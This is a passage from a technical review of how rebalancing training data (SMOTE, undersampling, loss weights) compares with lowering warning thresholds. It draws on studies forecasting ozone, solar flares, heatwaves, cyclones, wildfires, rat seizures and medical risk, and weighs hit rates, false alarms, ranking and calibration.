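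In *Prediction of daily maximum ozone threshold exceedances*, Gong and Ordieres-Meré (2016) forecast ozone in Hong Kong using resampled training data and ensembles, which pool the forecasts of several models. In a conference summary with the same title, Gong, Schultz and Kleinert (2019) identified the resampling methods as SMOTE and undersampling and described the forecasts as accurate. They reported that the ensembles performed significantly better than single models, and that adding weather and pollution data from neighbouring stations improved the forecasts further. These results come from using the methods together, so they are not evidence that resampling helped by itself.

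Recent work on neural networks has not settled the question. Sinaga, Yuhandri and Nurcahyo (2026), in *Development of cost-sensitive artificial neural network optimization*, still describe the main challenge as detecting rare pollution classes better without doing worse on the common ones. In 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a network that forecasts ozone from predicted weather. For days with an eight-hour maximum of at least 160 µg/m³, its hit rate was 83% on the North China Plain and 56% in the Yangtze River Delta. This 27-point gap is larger than the gain from augmentation anywhere in Germany, so hit rates from different places are weak evidence of which training method is better. Hit rates also don't measure how many false alarms a network raises.

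The most direct test with neural networks comes from Taiwan. In *Forecasting of ozone episode days by cost-sensitive neural network methods*, Tsai, Chang and Chiang (2009) used data from six stations and classified each day by its highest eight-hour average. One method penalised errors on high-ozone days more heavily in training, and the other moved the warning threshold. The two methods had similar ROC curves, as the theory predicts if the penalty mainly changes the odds without changing how days are ranked. Either method could beat a standard network if the forecaster chose a suitable ratio between the costs of a miss and a false alarm.

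The inputs made a clearer difference. As in Hong Kong, forecasts based on data from the whole region were much better than those based on data from a single site. Tsai and colleagues found that every method forecast high-ozone days poorly where the air was clean and such days were very rare.

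## Is the trade-off the same for other rare events?

Rebalancing usually makes models catch more solar flares, heatwaves and severe storms but also raise more false alarms, much as it does for ozone. The number of false alarms per hit ranges from about two for some heatwaves to many thousands for wildfires. Few studies report hits and false alarms both with and without rebalancing, so the number of added false alarms per extra hit is harder to establish than in the German ozone study.

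### Solar flares

A solar flare is a burst of radiation from the Sun that can disrupt radio communication and satellites. Forecasters usually try to predict the two strongest classes, M and X. *How to Train Your Flare Prediction Model* (Ahmadzadeh et al., 2021) compared several remedies for imbalanced data, using records of active regions, the magnetically disturbed areas where flares begin. Each case had 12 hours of measurements and counted as an event if an M or X flare occurred in the next 24 hours. In the period the paper describes in most detail, just under 5% of cases were events.

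The team used a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between two groups of cases, instead of a neural network. They divided the data into five periods, trained the model on one and tested it on another, and repeated this for all 20 combinations. The test data kept their natural proportions.

| Training | Average success index |
|---|---|
| No rebalancing | 0.18 |
| Oversampling | 0.52 |
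| Weighted loss | 0.60 |
| Undersampling | 0.61 |

Because this index is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, undersampling must have raised the hit rate by at least 43 percentage points unless it lowered the false alarm rate. The paper doesn't give the two rates separately, but it reports a Heidke skill score, which measures improvement over random guessing and depends on the base rate, of 0.24 for what appears to be the weighted model. Events make up just under 5% of cases, so the two scores imply a hit rate of about 77% and a false alarm rate of about 17%, or more than four false alarms per hit.

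The two scores can differ sharply. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues give an example with 100 events in 5,100 cases. A model with 80 hits and no false alarms has the same success index (0.80) as one with 90 hits and 500 false alarms, but their Heidke scores are 0.89 and 0.23.

Flare researchers still favour the success index because it lets them compare results from balanced and natural data, as *Machine learning in solar physics* (2023) explains. Forecasters who issue real warnings look at the hit rate and the false alarm ratio instead, according to *Advances and Challenges in Solar Flare Prediction* (2025).

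Neural networks that forecast flares also need some kind of adjustment. *ARENA* (2026) describes a network that predicted "no flare" in nearly every case when trained without undersampling. Weighted sampling and a weighted loss reduced the problem, but undersampling to equal numbers gave the best results on validation data.

*Solar Flare Prediction Using Long Short-term Memory (LSTM) and Decomposition-LSTM* (2025) tested six versions of a network that processes measurements in sequence. More resampling raised the hit rate for large flares in all six but slightly lowered overall accuracy and the share of small flares recognised. A small flare classified as large is a false alarm, so this is the usual trade-off. The Heidke score did not improve significantly.

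### Heatwaves and tropical cyclones

Jacques-Dumas, Ragone and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Extreme Heatwave Forecast*, used far more data, 1,000 simulated years from a climate model. Their event was a 14-day summer period in which the average temperature over France was unusually high for the time of year. They used three thresholds, exceeded in 5%, 2.5% and 1.25% of cases. Their forecasts came from a convolutional network, which detects patterns in maps, in this case maps of surface temperature and of pressure patterns about 5 km up. They trained it on 900 years, tested it on the other 100 with heatwaves at their natural frequency, and repeated the experiment 40 times.

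At the 5% level, the natural ratio is 19 ordinary cases per heatwave, which gave a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.36. The coefficient rose to 0.39 with 10 ordinary cases per heatwave and to 0.44 with 4 or 2, then fell to 0.41 with equal numbers.

The coefficient can rise and fall in this way without the network becoming better at recognising heatwaves. In the earlier 10,000-day ozone example, it rises from 0.41 at k = 1 to 0.45 at k = 10 and then falls to 0.35 at k = 49, even though rebalancing leaves the ranking of days unchanged. A moderate number of extra warnings improves the match with events, but a larger number makes it worse.

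Trained on two ordinary cases per heatwave, the network caught 70% of the 5% heatwaves and had a false alarm rate of 7.6%, or about two false alarms per hit. Jacques-Dumas and colleagues don't give these rates for training without undersampling, so the number of false alarms added for each extra hit is unknown.

In *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks*, Miloshevich and colleagues (2022) kept one in ten ordinary cases and then converted the forecast probabilities back to the natural base rate. They wanted accurate probabilities rather than more warnings, and undersampling saved them time and computer memory.

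*Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (2026) also uses partial balancing, to forecast the rapid intensification of tropical cyclones, defined as a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. About 5% of the test images showed storms that would soon intensify this fast, and weighted sampling raised their share in training to 20%. That makes k about 5 and leaves four ordinary cases per event, a ratio that also worked well for the 5% heatwaves.

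Only about 30 cyclones form in the western North Pacific each year. *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Tropical Cyclogenesis in the Western North Pacific* (2025) reports that undersampling and loss weights together improved its network for cyclone formation there.

An early exception is *Towards prediction of rapid intensification in tropical cyclones with recurrent neural networks* (2017), which reports that adding positive cases slightly lowered the false positive rate. If the added cases were new storms rather than copies, they may have given the network information that rebalancing alone cannot provide.

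### Severe storms over the Bay of Bengal

*Breaking the Statistical Similarity Trap in Extreme Convection Detection* (Munim, 2025) presents DART, a network that turns coarse weather maps into detailed images of cloud temperature around Bangladesh. Very cold cloud tops are a sign of violent updraughts, so Munim counted any pixel at 220 kelvin (−53 °C) or below as an event. All the images came from times with an atmospheric river (a long band of moist air), and about 20% of the test pixels counted as events, so events were not especially rare.

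A simple regression model produced images that had a 97.9% correlation with the real ones but a critical success index of zero. Munim argues from this result that ordinary measures of accuracy reward blurry forecasts that miss extremes. However, this model's typical error was 94 kelvin, compared with 9 to 15 for the neural networks in the main comparison, so blurring was not its main problem. A forecast 94 kelvin too warm at every pixel would correlate perfectly with the real images but show no dangerous cloud.

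DART reached an index of 0.273 and marked about 2.5 times as many pixels as contained events. This ratio, the frequency bias, is an average over images and can be very high for images with few event pixels, so the overall excess may be smaller.

Munim rebalanced the data in two ways for this result, drawing images with more event pixels more often in training and giving those pixels 10 or 25 times the usual weight in part of the loss. Judging from the published mean and spread of event pixels per image, the sampling raised the share of event pixels in the training data from 19% to between 31% and 38%, so k was only about 2 or 3.

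| Model | Oversampling | Extra loss weight | Critical success index | Hit rate | Frequency bias | Heidke score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention U-Net | No | No | 0.198 | – | – | – |
| Attention U-Net | Yes | Yes | 0.270 | 90% | 6.72 | 0.047 |
| DART | Yes | No | 0.216 | 34% | 1.29 | 0.152 |
| DART | Yes | Yes | 0.273 | 57% | 2.52 | 0.148 |

Munim never trained DART without oversampling, so these results cannot show how much of its score came from oversampling. The two DART rows differ only in the extra loss weight, which raised the hit rate by 23 percentage points and nearly doubled the frequency bias, while the Heidke score stayed about the same.

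The Attention U-Net, a standard type of image network, has scores with and without rebalancing, but they come from different sets of images. The score without rebalancing appears to cover all 150 test images, while the score with rebalancing covers only the 111 in which at least 1% of pixels were events. If the other 39 images scored zero, leaving them out would alone raise the score without rebalancing from 0.198 to 0.268. Oversampling and loss weighting may therefore have added almost nothing to the U-Net's critical success index.

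Even DART's critical success index of 0.273 is modest for such common events. Marking every pixel as dangerous would score about 0.26, because the index would then equal the share of event pixels in the 111 images.

### Natural base rates and new animals

A model can perform well on a balanced test and still be useless in practice. *Quantum-Assisted Optimization Guided by Machine-Learned Risk Maps for Aerial Surveillance Routing* (2026) includes a wildfire model made of decision trees. The model detected 83% of fires both on a balanced test set and at natural proportions. Its precision fell from 77% on the balanced set to about zero at natural proportions, because fires made up only 0.0012% of the data. With the balanced set's false alarm rate of 25%, only about one warning in 25,000 would be correct at natural proportions.

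Performance can also fall because the new cases differ from those used in training. Budde, Maksimenko and colleagues (2022), in *Seizure Prediction in Genetic Rat Models of Absence Epilepsy*, studied rats that have hundreds of brief seizures a day. A simple algorithm raised an alarm when signals from three electrodes in the brain showed a rhythm that often precedes a seizure. In nine rats, it caught an average of 368 out of 409 seizures per day and raised 9,388 false alarms. The team trained a random forest on equal numbers of true and false alarms from six other rats to tell the two apart.

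The team measured the forest's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true alarms it kept and the share of false alarms it rejected. This was 73% on unseen recordings from the six training rats but 51% on 24-hour recordings from the nine new rats, where chance would give 50%. The main cause of the fall must be differences between the animals, possibly including the exact positions of the electrodes. Neither the base rate nor the recording length can explain it, because balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate and the training rats' recordings also lasted 24 hours.

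The natural base rate also affects precision. Suppose the forest had kept 73% of true alarms and rejected 73% of false ones in the new rats. Its precision would have been 73% on a balanced test but only about 10% in real use, where false alarms outnumbered true ones by about 25 to 1. At the rates the team actually measured in those rats, precision was about 4%, no better than accepting every alarm.

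Budde and colleagues improved the forest while keeping the numbers of true and false alarms equal. They repeated each true alarm four times and included four times as many different false alarms. Balanced accuracy in the new rats rose to 63%, probably because the forest had learned from a wider range of false alarms. This version cut false alarms to about 2,700 a day, but hits fell to 200, a loss of one hit for about every 40 false alarms removed.

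In *Prediction of aflatoxin contamination outbreaks in Texas corn*, Castano-Duque, Avila and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between test results and real use. They forecast which counties' corn would exceed 20 parts per billion of aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces. They used SMOTE to double the number of contaminated cases from 155 to 310 (k = 2), against 463 others. They applied SMOTE before splitting off the test set, which is a common mistake, and balanced accuracy on that set was above 90%.

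On the 2013 data, which the team had kept out of this process, their best neural network caught 5 of 7 outbreaks and raised 12 false alarms in 47 other counties, for a balanced accuracy of 73%. They did not train a version without SMOTE, so SMOTE's effect on hits and false alarms is unknown.

### How well the model separates events from other cases

The following results all come from rebalanced models, at or converted to natural proportions. The flare rates are the estimates worked out above.

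| Event | Base rate | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Hit rate ÷ false alarm rate | False alarms per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated corn | 13% | 71% | 26% | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Heatwaves, top 5% | 5% | 70% | 7.6% | 9 | 2.1 |
| Solar flares | just under 5% | 77% | 17% | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Rat seizures (share of alarms) | 4% | 54% | 29% | 1.9 | 13 |
| Heatwaves, top 1.25% | 1.25% | 59% | 2.7% | 22 | 3.6 |
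| Wildfires | 0.0012% | 83% | 25% | 3.3 | 25,000 |

Rarity alone does not determine the number of false alarms. The most extreme heatwaves were about four times as rare as the flares, but their forecasts had fewer false alarms per hit because the heatwave network separated events from ordinary cases much better.

A simple model shows how strongly separation affects the price of extra hits. Suppose a forecaster gives each day a risk score, and the scores of event days and ordinary days follow normal distributions with the same spread. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, measures how well the scores separate the two groups. With a base rate of 2%, raising the hit rate from 50% to 80% has these costs:

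| Distance between averages | False alarm rate at 50% hits | False alarm rate at 80% hits | Extra false alarms per extra hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 44% | 45 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 12% | 16 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 2.3 |

Halving the base rate would roughly double the last column.

Better inputs can help a network separate events from non-events. When Jacques-Dumas and colleagues gave their network only the pressure maps, it caught 56% of the 5% heatwaves with a false alarm rate of 14%. Adding the temperature maps raised the hit rate to 70% and cut the false alarm rate to 7.6%, whereas rebalancing the training data of an ideal network cannot improve both rates at once.

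Some events are hard to tell apart from non-events because a chance trigger decides whether they happen. Two forests may be equally hot and dry, but only one catches fire. *CanadaFireSat* (2025), a set of satellite images and weather data for testing wildfire forecasts, includes a harder test set in which ignition distinguishes burned from unburned areas. The paper reports that results depend on which unburned areas are included.

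The choice of ordinary cases matters in training too. One of the undersampling schemes that Ahmadzadeh and colleagues tested kept 5% of each type of ordinary case. Another kept equal numbers of each type, and so kept 1 in 32 of the cases with moderate flares but only 1 in 210 of the quiet cases. The first scored better. *Challenges with Extreme Class-Imbalance and Temporal Coherence* (2019), an earlier study of the same kind of flare data, also found that an oversampling scheme that preserved the natural mix within each group performed better than one that did not.

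### How many events are available for training

The heatwave study shows why the number of events matters as well as their proportion. At the 1.25% level, the training data contained about 8,100 heatwave cases, but the climate model supplied eight cases a day, so they came from only about 1,000 days. Fully balancing the data meant discarding 97.5% of all training cases.

Jacques-Dumas and colleagues tried to make up for the shortage with transfer learning. They trained the network on the 5% heatwaves first, continued with the 2.5% heatwaves and finished with the 1.25% ones. These are the average Matthews coefficients for the rarest group:

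| Ordinary cases per heatwave | Trained from scratch | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|
| 79 (no undersampling) | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.34 |

Training from scratch gave erratic results and did very badly with full balancing. With transfer learning, full balancing was almost as good as the best setting. At two ordinary cases per heatwave, transfer learning raised the hit rate from 15% to 59% and lowered the false alarm rate from 4.7% to 2.7%.

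Transfer learning's advantage over training from scratch may be larger than the coefficients suggest. The hit and false alarm rates for training from scratch imply a coefficient of about 0.05 rather than the reported 0.29, probably because the team reported the best coefficient from ten passes through the training data. But transfer learning also gave the network more training, so the milder heatwaves may not account for the whole improvement.

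Real records of extreme events are often much smaller. The Sun produces only dozens of X-class flares in each cycle of about 11 years. *Physics-Informed Diffusion Model for Generating Synthetic Extreme Rare Weather Events Data* (2026) uses 140,514 observations of tropical cyclones, of which only 202 belong to the most extreme class. One cyclone can supply several observations, so the number of separate storms is probably smaller still. The paper generates artificial storms to make up for the shortage, but forecasts from models trained on them depend on how realistic those storms are.

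### Clustering in time

When events come in clusters, random splits can make the trade-off look milder than it is, as they may have done in Germany. Consecutive cases in the flare data share 11 of their 12 hours. Ahmadzadeh and colleagues' weighted model had an average success index of 0.92 with random splits, but 0.60 when the team trained and tested it on different periods.

Base rates also change over time. Among years with at least 50 counties in the Texas corn data, the share of contaminated counties ranged from 10% in 2021 to 47% in 2018. Even before SMOTE, the odds of contamination in the training data were more than twice as high as in 2013. SMOTE doubled them, so the network learned from odds about 4.5 times those in 2013. A year with few events after several with many can therefore bring many false alarms, even when the training data are only slightly rebalanced.

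Clustering can help real forecasts, because an event today often makes another one tomorrow more likely. A forecast that simply repeats today's conditions may therefore be hard to beat. In *Community Odour Reports as a Forecastable Sensor of Fugitive Emissions*, Pearce, Smith and colleagues (2026) forecast how many residents would report smells from a British landfill site. One day ahead, they could not establish that their system was better than forecasts based on persistence.

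### Lead time

Forecasts further ahead are less certain, so each extra hit usually comes with more false alarms. In the 10,000-day ozone example, the ideal probability network with k = 10 catches 74 exceedances with 198 false alarms. If a longer lead time raised the uncertainty of each forecast from 15 to 20 µg/m³, catching the same number would produce about 590 false alarms.

Pearce and colleagues' landfill forecasts predicted the number of reports, not a rare event, but their skill also fell with lead time, from a score of 0.64 one day ahead to 0.50 four days ahead. Forecasts based on persistence lost skill faster, and the system clearly beat them at four days.

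This problem did not affect DART's tests because the inputs were reconstructions of the weather at the time of each image. In real use, DART would receive weather forecasts, whose errors would probably add both misses and false alarms.

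## Does rebalancing achieve more than lowering the warning threshold?

A forecaster who wants to catch more events can either rebalance the training data or train an ordinary network and lower its warning threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the forecaster along the network's ROC curve, so hits and false alarms rise together. Rebalancing achieves more than this only if it raises the curve, catching more events with the same number of false alarms. In theory it should not, because rebalancing multiplies the odds in every forecast by the same factor, which leaves the ranking of the days unchanged. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) derives the same result and illustrates it with simulated data.

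Real networks can depart from the theory because they learn from limited data and their training may stop too early. In studies of medical risk models, rebalancing mostly moved the models along their curves and made their probabilities too high. It raised the curve for some types of model, but often only to the level a simpler model reached without rebalancing. The evidence from large image-recognition networks is mixed.

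### How to compare at equal false alarms

In the 10,000-day ozone example, training an ideal network with k = 10 raises the hits from 24 to 74, with 198 false alarms. Lowering the ordinary network's threshold to 9% gives the same result. If a real rebalanced network caught 80 exceedances with 198 false alarms, changing the threshold could not have provided the 6 extra hits.

For a fair comparison, the forecaster first decides how many false alarms are acceptable, then finds the threshold at which each network raises that many on validation data with natural proportions. The forecaster applies those thresholds to a separate test period and counts the hits. The networks will rarely raise exactly the same number of false alarms in the test period, so it helps to also plot both ROC curves for that period and compare the hit rates at the same false alarm rate.

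Most studies instead report the area under the ROC curve, which is the average hit rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%. The warning threshold does not affect this area, so a larger area means better ranking overall. But most of the area comes from false alarm rates that are too high for all but a few warning systems. At a base rate of 2%, a false alarm rate of 10% means about five false alarms for every event, and nine tenths of the range being averaged lies above that rate. Two curves can also cross, so the network with the larger area may catch fewer events at the false alarm rate that matters.

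Small differences in area have modest effects on the hit rate. In the earlier model, where the risk scores of events and non-events follow two normal distributions, an area of 0.83 corresponds to a hit rate of 38% at a false alarm rate of 5%, and an area of 0.82 corresponds to 36%.

Intharah and colleagues show how much the choice of score matters. In their own benchmark, they trained six types of model on 106 datasets with and without SMOTE, which gave 636 comparisons:

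| Score | Depends on the warning threshold | Share of comparisons in which SMOTE scored better |
|---|---|---|
| G-mean | Yes | 83.5% |
| F1 | Yes | 61.8% |
| Area under the ROC curve | No | 49.7% |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | No | 34.3% |

The G-mean is the square root of the product of the hit rate and the share of non-events that get no warning. F1 combines precision with the hit rate, and the precision–recall area averages precision over all hit rates. SMOTE usually improved the G-mean but improved the ROC area only half the time, as expected if it mostly moved models along their ROC curves. With random forests and gradient boosting (decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones), tuning the threshold alone gave a higher G-mean than SMOTE, by a median of about 0.04.

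Few studies of SMOTE could have detected this. Of the 71 that Intharah and colleagues examined, only three compared a new method with moving the threshold, and only one with using class weights.

Tuning the threshold does not always help either. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (2026) compares remedies on 45 tasks. Tuning raised F1 by an average of 0.12 on tasks with 15 to 40 ordinary cases per event (a base rate of about 2.4% to 6%). The gain was 0.045 with more than 100 ordinary cases per event, and there was none with fewer than 5. On one credit card fraud dataset, tuning made no difference to a random forest's performance, and SMOTE made it worse.

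### Overestimated risks in medicine

Medical researchers have tested rebalancing more carefully than most, because doctors use the predicted probabilities themselves. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) used logistic regression to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant from the woman's age, the tumour's size and the number of small growths in it. Their data covered 3,369 women, 20% of them with malignant tumours. They trained models on four fifths of the data, either without rebalancing or with undersampling, repetition or SMOTE, and tested them on the rest at natural proportions.

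The ROC area was 0.79 to 0.80 for every version. With a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary model identified 31% of the women with malignant tumours and correctly cleared 96% of the others. Rebalancing gave similar results to lowering the ordinary model's threshold to the base rate. Both identified 69% to 75% of the women with malignant tumours and correctly cleared 74% to 78% of the others, adding about two false alarms for each extra malignancy detected.

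The probabilities, however, were very different. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the calibration intercept, which shows how far the logarithm of the forecast odds is from the truth on average. Zero is ideal, and a negative value means the forecast risks are too high. The ordinary model's intercept was 0.06. Full balancing multiplied the odds in the training data by 4.2, so in theory the intercept should be −ln 4.2, or −1.44. The measured values were between −1.32 and −1.50.

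To see what such errors would do to decisions, the team calculated the net benefit. For a doctor who treats everyone whose risk is above t,

net benefit = [hits − t/(1 − t) × false alarms] ÷ all patients

The rebalanced models had a negative net benefit at thresholds of 0.3 and above, so treating nobody would have been better than following them.

The team also simulated 24 situations, with 2,500 or 5,000 training cases, 3 to 24 inputs and base rates of 30%, 10% or 1%. They repeated each simulation 2,000 times. Rebalancing never raised the median ROC area, and undersampling often lowered it, especially with few events and many inputs. At a base rate of 1%, the ordinary model with a threshold of 0.5 typically detected no events, but lowering the threshold solved this as well as rebalancing did.

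These results come from logistic regression, a simple model, and may not hold for more flexible ones. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, repeated the test with logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests, XGBoost (a popular form of gradient boosting) and two methods with built-in undersampling. They simulated 18 situations with base rates of 50%, 20% or 2%. At the two lower rates, rebalancing nearly always made the forecast risks too high. The exception was a random forest trained with repeated events, which stayed well calibrated at a base rate of 20%. However, it was not well calibrated on real data from intensive care patients, 17% of whom died within 90 days.

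Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration did not always repair the damage, but they tested only a correction that shifted the log odds by the same amount for every patient. This fixes odds that are all too high by the same factor, but not predictions that are too spread out. At a base rate of 2%, XGBoost trained with repeated events had a calibration slope of 0.25, compared with 0.84 after ordinary training. A slope of 0.25 means that the predicted differences between patients, in log odds, were about four times too large.

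Liu got better results with corrections that can also change the spread, such as Platt scaling. Across five datasets with base rates from 1.4% to 35%, the average gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.052 without resampling and 0.061 after SMOTE. Platt scaling reduced the gap after SMOTE to 0.021. Liu did not apply it to the models trained without resampling, so it is unclear whether SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone.

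Liu also varied the amount of SMOTE. As the number of artificial events grew, the gap for gradient boosting increased slightly but steadily, from 0.082 to 0.089, while the ROC area rose slightly, from 0.859 to 0.864.

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of real medical data, covering ten problems and 605,842 patients, with base rates from 1.9% to 34.9%. They retrained models, including logistic regression, several types of tree ensemble and a neural network, with each of three remedies that fully balanced the training data. The median ROC area changed by −0.002 with repetition, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, for which lower is better, worsened by a median of 0.029 to 0.080.

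The neural network is the most relevant case here. It used survey answers from 253,680 American adults, 13.9% of whom had diabetes, to estimate whether a person had the disease.

| Training data | ROC area | Brier score | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.098 | −0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.82 | 0.173 | −1.71 |
| Undersampling | 0.82 | 0.183 | −1.83 |
| SMOTE | 0.80 | 0.160 | −1.47 |

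In theory, full balancing should give an intercept of −1.82, which is almost exactly the value found with undersampling. Rebalancing therefore changed this network's odds much as the formula predicts. It also made the network's ranking slightly worse.

One of the other comparisons, for deaths from heart disease, may have been between two rebalanced models. The "original" logistic regression had an intercept of −3.30, about what full balancing would cause at that base rate, so it may already have used class weights.

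Calibration has received much less attention outside medicine. None of the 71 studies that Intharah and colleagues examined reported a measure of it. In a separate search for evidence of harm, they found 14 studies, mostly in health care, that compared calibration with and without oversampling. Calibration was worse with oversampling in nine of them and no worse in four, and one had mixed results.

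### Models that did rank cases better

Carriero and colleagues' simulations also provide some of the clearest evidence that rebalancing can raise the ROC curve. These are the median areas at a base rate of 2%, with 1,797 training cases, of which about 36 were events:

| Training data | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
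| Undersampling | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Repetition | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| SMOTE | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The support vector machine improved greatly with undersampling, even with only about 72 cases left to learn from. In the model with two normal distributions, its hit rate at a false alarm rate of 5% would rise from 19% to 41%, which no change of threshold could achieve. But this only brought it level with logistic regression on ordinary data, and XGBoost got worse with every remedy. Carriero and colleagues also tuned the support vector machine less thoroughly than the random forest, so its poor result on ordinary data may be partly due to its settings.

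A larger benchmark also supports rebalancing for weaker models. Intharah and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Kovács, who tested 85 oversampling methods on 104 datasets. Compared with no oversampling, SMOTE raised the average ROC area from 0.857 to 0.900 for a support vector machine and from 0.812 to 0.881 for a single decision tree. A small neural network also did better with SMOTE. But the study did not include strong tree ensembles, and in Intharah and colleagues' own benchmark, SMOTE did not significantly change the ROC area of random forests or gradient boosting.

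They also tested TabPFN, a large neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial datasets so that it can make predictions from a new table of data straight away. On 38 tasks, SMOTE lowered TabPFN's ROC area by a median of 0.017 and its precision–recall area by a median of 0.032. Without resampling, TabPFN ranked cases better than the random forest and gradient boosting did with or without SMOTE.

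A larger ROC area is not always an improvement for rare events. One of Andersen and colleagues' models, a random forest, predicted whether an intensive care patient's next blood sugar reading would be dangerously low, which happened in 1.85% of 3.7 million cases. Undersampling raised its ROC area from 0.88 to 0.91, the only clear gain in the study, but lowered its precision–recall area from 0.22 to 0.19. The two forests' ROC curves probably cross, with the undersampled forest detecting more events at high false alarm rates but fewer at the low rates where most warnings would have to be issued.

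Among neural networks that output a probability, the most favourable result comes from a small study, *CaresAI at CT-DEB26* (2026), which describes models for detecting dosing errors in clinical trials. Class weights made almost no difference to the ROC area of logistic regression, which stayed between 0.791 and 0.798. For the neural network, the area was 0.806 without weights and averaged 0.835 with them. In the model with two normal distributions, that increase would raise the hit rate at a false alarm rate of 5% from about 34% to about 39%. The paper gives only one result without weights, so some of the gain could come from an unlucky training run for the unweighted network. The diabetes network had far more data, and its ranking did not improve.

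### Do networks learn better features from balanced data?

The early layers of a deep network turn its inputs into new quantities, called features, and the last layer turns the features into a forecast. If most training batches contain no rare events, the early layers may never learn the features that distinguish those events. Lowering the threshold would not help then, because the network's output would lack the information needed to detect them.

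In *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*, Buda, Maki and Mazurowski (2017) tested rebalancing on three image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), ten kinds of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and 1,000 kinds of things (ImageNet). They removed images from some classes to make them rare, then repeated the remaining images in those classes until all classes were the same size again. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, repetition usually raised the average ROC area and never lowered it by much. It also made training steadier and did not cause overfitting.

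On ImageNet, repetition lowered the area. When 900 of the 1,000 classes had a hundredth as many pictures as the rest, the area fell from between 90 and 91 to about 88, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The fall was probably real, because the three results with repetition were within 0.3 points of each other and the three without it were within 0.7. Buda and colleagues warn that such a difference could be due to chance because results for the same method sometimes varied by more than 4 points, but that variation occurred with undersampling.

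The gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because there were ten classes instead of two. With more than two classes, rebalancing can change the ranking of pictures even if the network learns nothing new. Suppose a network has to recognise cats and dogs, which are both rare, and birds, which are common, and rebalancing counts cats and dogs ten times as much:

| | Cat | Dog | Bird | Cat after rebalancing |
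|---|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 10% | 10% | 80% | 36% |
| Second picture | 8% | 0% | 92% | 47% |

The first picture is more likely to be a cat before rebalancing, and the second is more likely afterwards. Buda and colleagues tested their networks on equal numbers of each class, for which the rebalanced order is correct. This change in order could account for some or all of the gain. It cannot happen with a yes-or-no event such as an ozone exceedance, because the event has only one alternative.

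In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) separated a network's features from its final decision. They used three image datasets with many rare classes, and in two of these the rarest had only five training images. They first trained whole networks with natural or balanced sampling, then retrained only the last layer, giving every class equal influence. Natural sampling produced the best features, and adjusting the last layer was enough to beat more complicated methods that rebalanced the training of the whole network.

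This suggests that rebalancing helped mainly by changing the final decision. Retraining the last layer differs slightly from lowering a threshold, because it can give the features new weights and so change how cases are ranked. It takes much less computation than retraining the whole network. Kang and colleagues measured accuracy on balanced test sets, which favours any shift towards the rare classes, so we cannot tell from their results whether hits rose for the same number of false alarms.

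Buda and colleagues had tried the reverse order, training networks on balanced data and then adjusting only the last layers on the natural proportions. The results were usually between those of ordinary training and full rebalancing. So where repetition had helped, some of the benefit survived, perhaps because the features had improved. But the second stage used a much lower learning rate, so it may not have undone all of the first stage's effect on the last layers.

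Later evidence is mixed. *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021), a survey, reports Kang and colleagues' finding but also cites a study in which more balanced features helped. In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance* (2023), Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues matched the best specialised methods just by tuning ordinary settings, such as the batch size and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights). Some of the apparent benefit of rebalancing may therefore come from comparing it with a poorly tuned network.

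The benefit may also be larger when there are fewer rare examples. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) tests losses that give rare classes more influence in networks that identify cell types. Across 19 rare types, the gain in F1 was larger for those with fewer training examples (a correlation of −0.77 between the gain and the logarithm of the number of examples). But the gain reported for each type came from the best of six losses. Scores for types with few examples probably vary more by chance, so picking the best of six would exaggerate their gains the most. F1 also depends on the decision rule, so the gains may not reflect better ranking.

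### Faster training and fading weights

Rebalancing might also help by speeding up training. An ordinary network may learn the low base rate quickly but take much longer to learn which days are dangerous. If the forecaster stops training early, a network trained on more exceedances could have a higher ROC curve. Training the ordinary network for longer might close the gap, so a fair test must train both networks until their validation results stop improving.

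Very long training creates the opposite problem for loss weights, whose effect faded in Byrd and Lipton's experiments with pictures of cats and dogs. By the end of training, networks with 17 different weightings gave very similar answers. On average, 82% of them agreed on the label of a test picture. Networks with the same weighting but different random starting points agreed on 78%, so the weights mattered no more than chance differences between training runs. (The first figure is somewhat flattering, because each weighting's answer was a majority vote of nine networks.)

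The fading can take a long time. When Byrd and Lipton trained a language model to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle, while such models are usually trained for three or four. Training for many practical networks therefore stops while the weights still have an effect, and the size of that effect depends on when it stops. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the cats-and-dogs experiment and found the same fading by 500 passes. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains the fading mathematically for networks that can separate their training classes perfectly.

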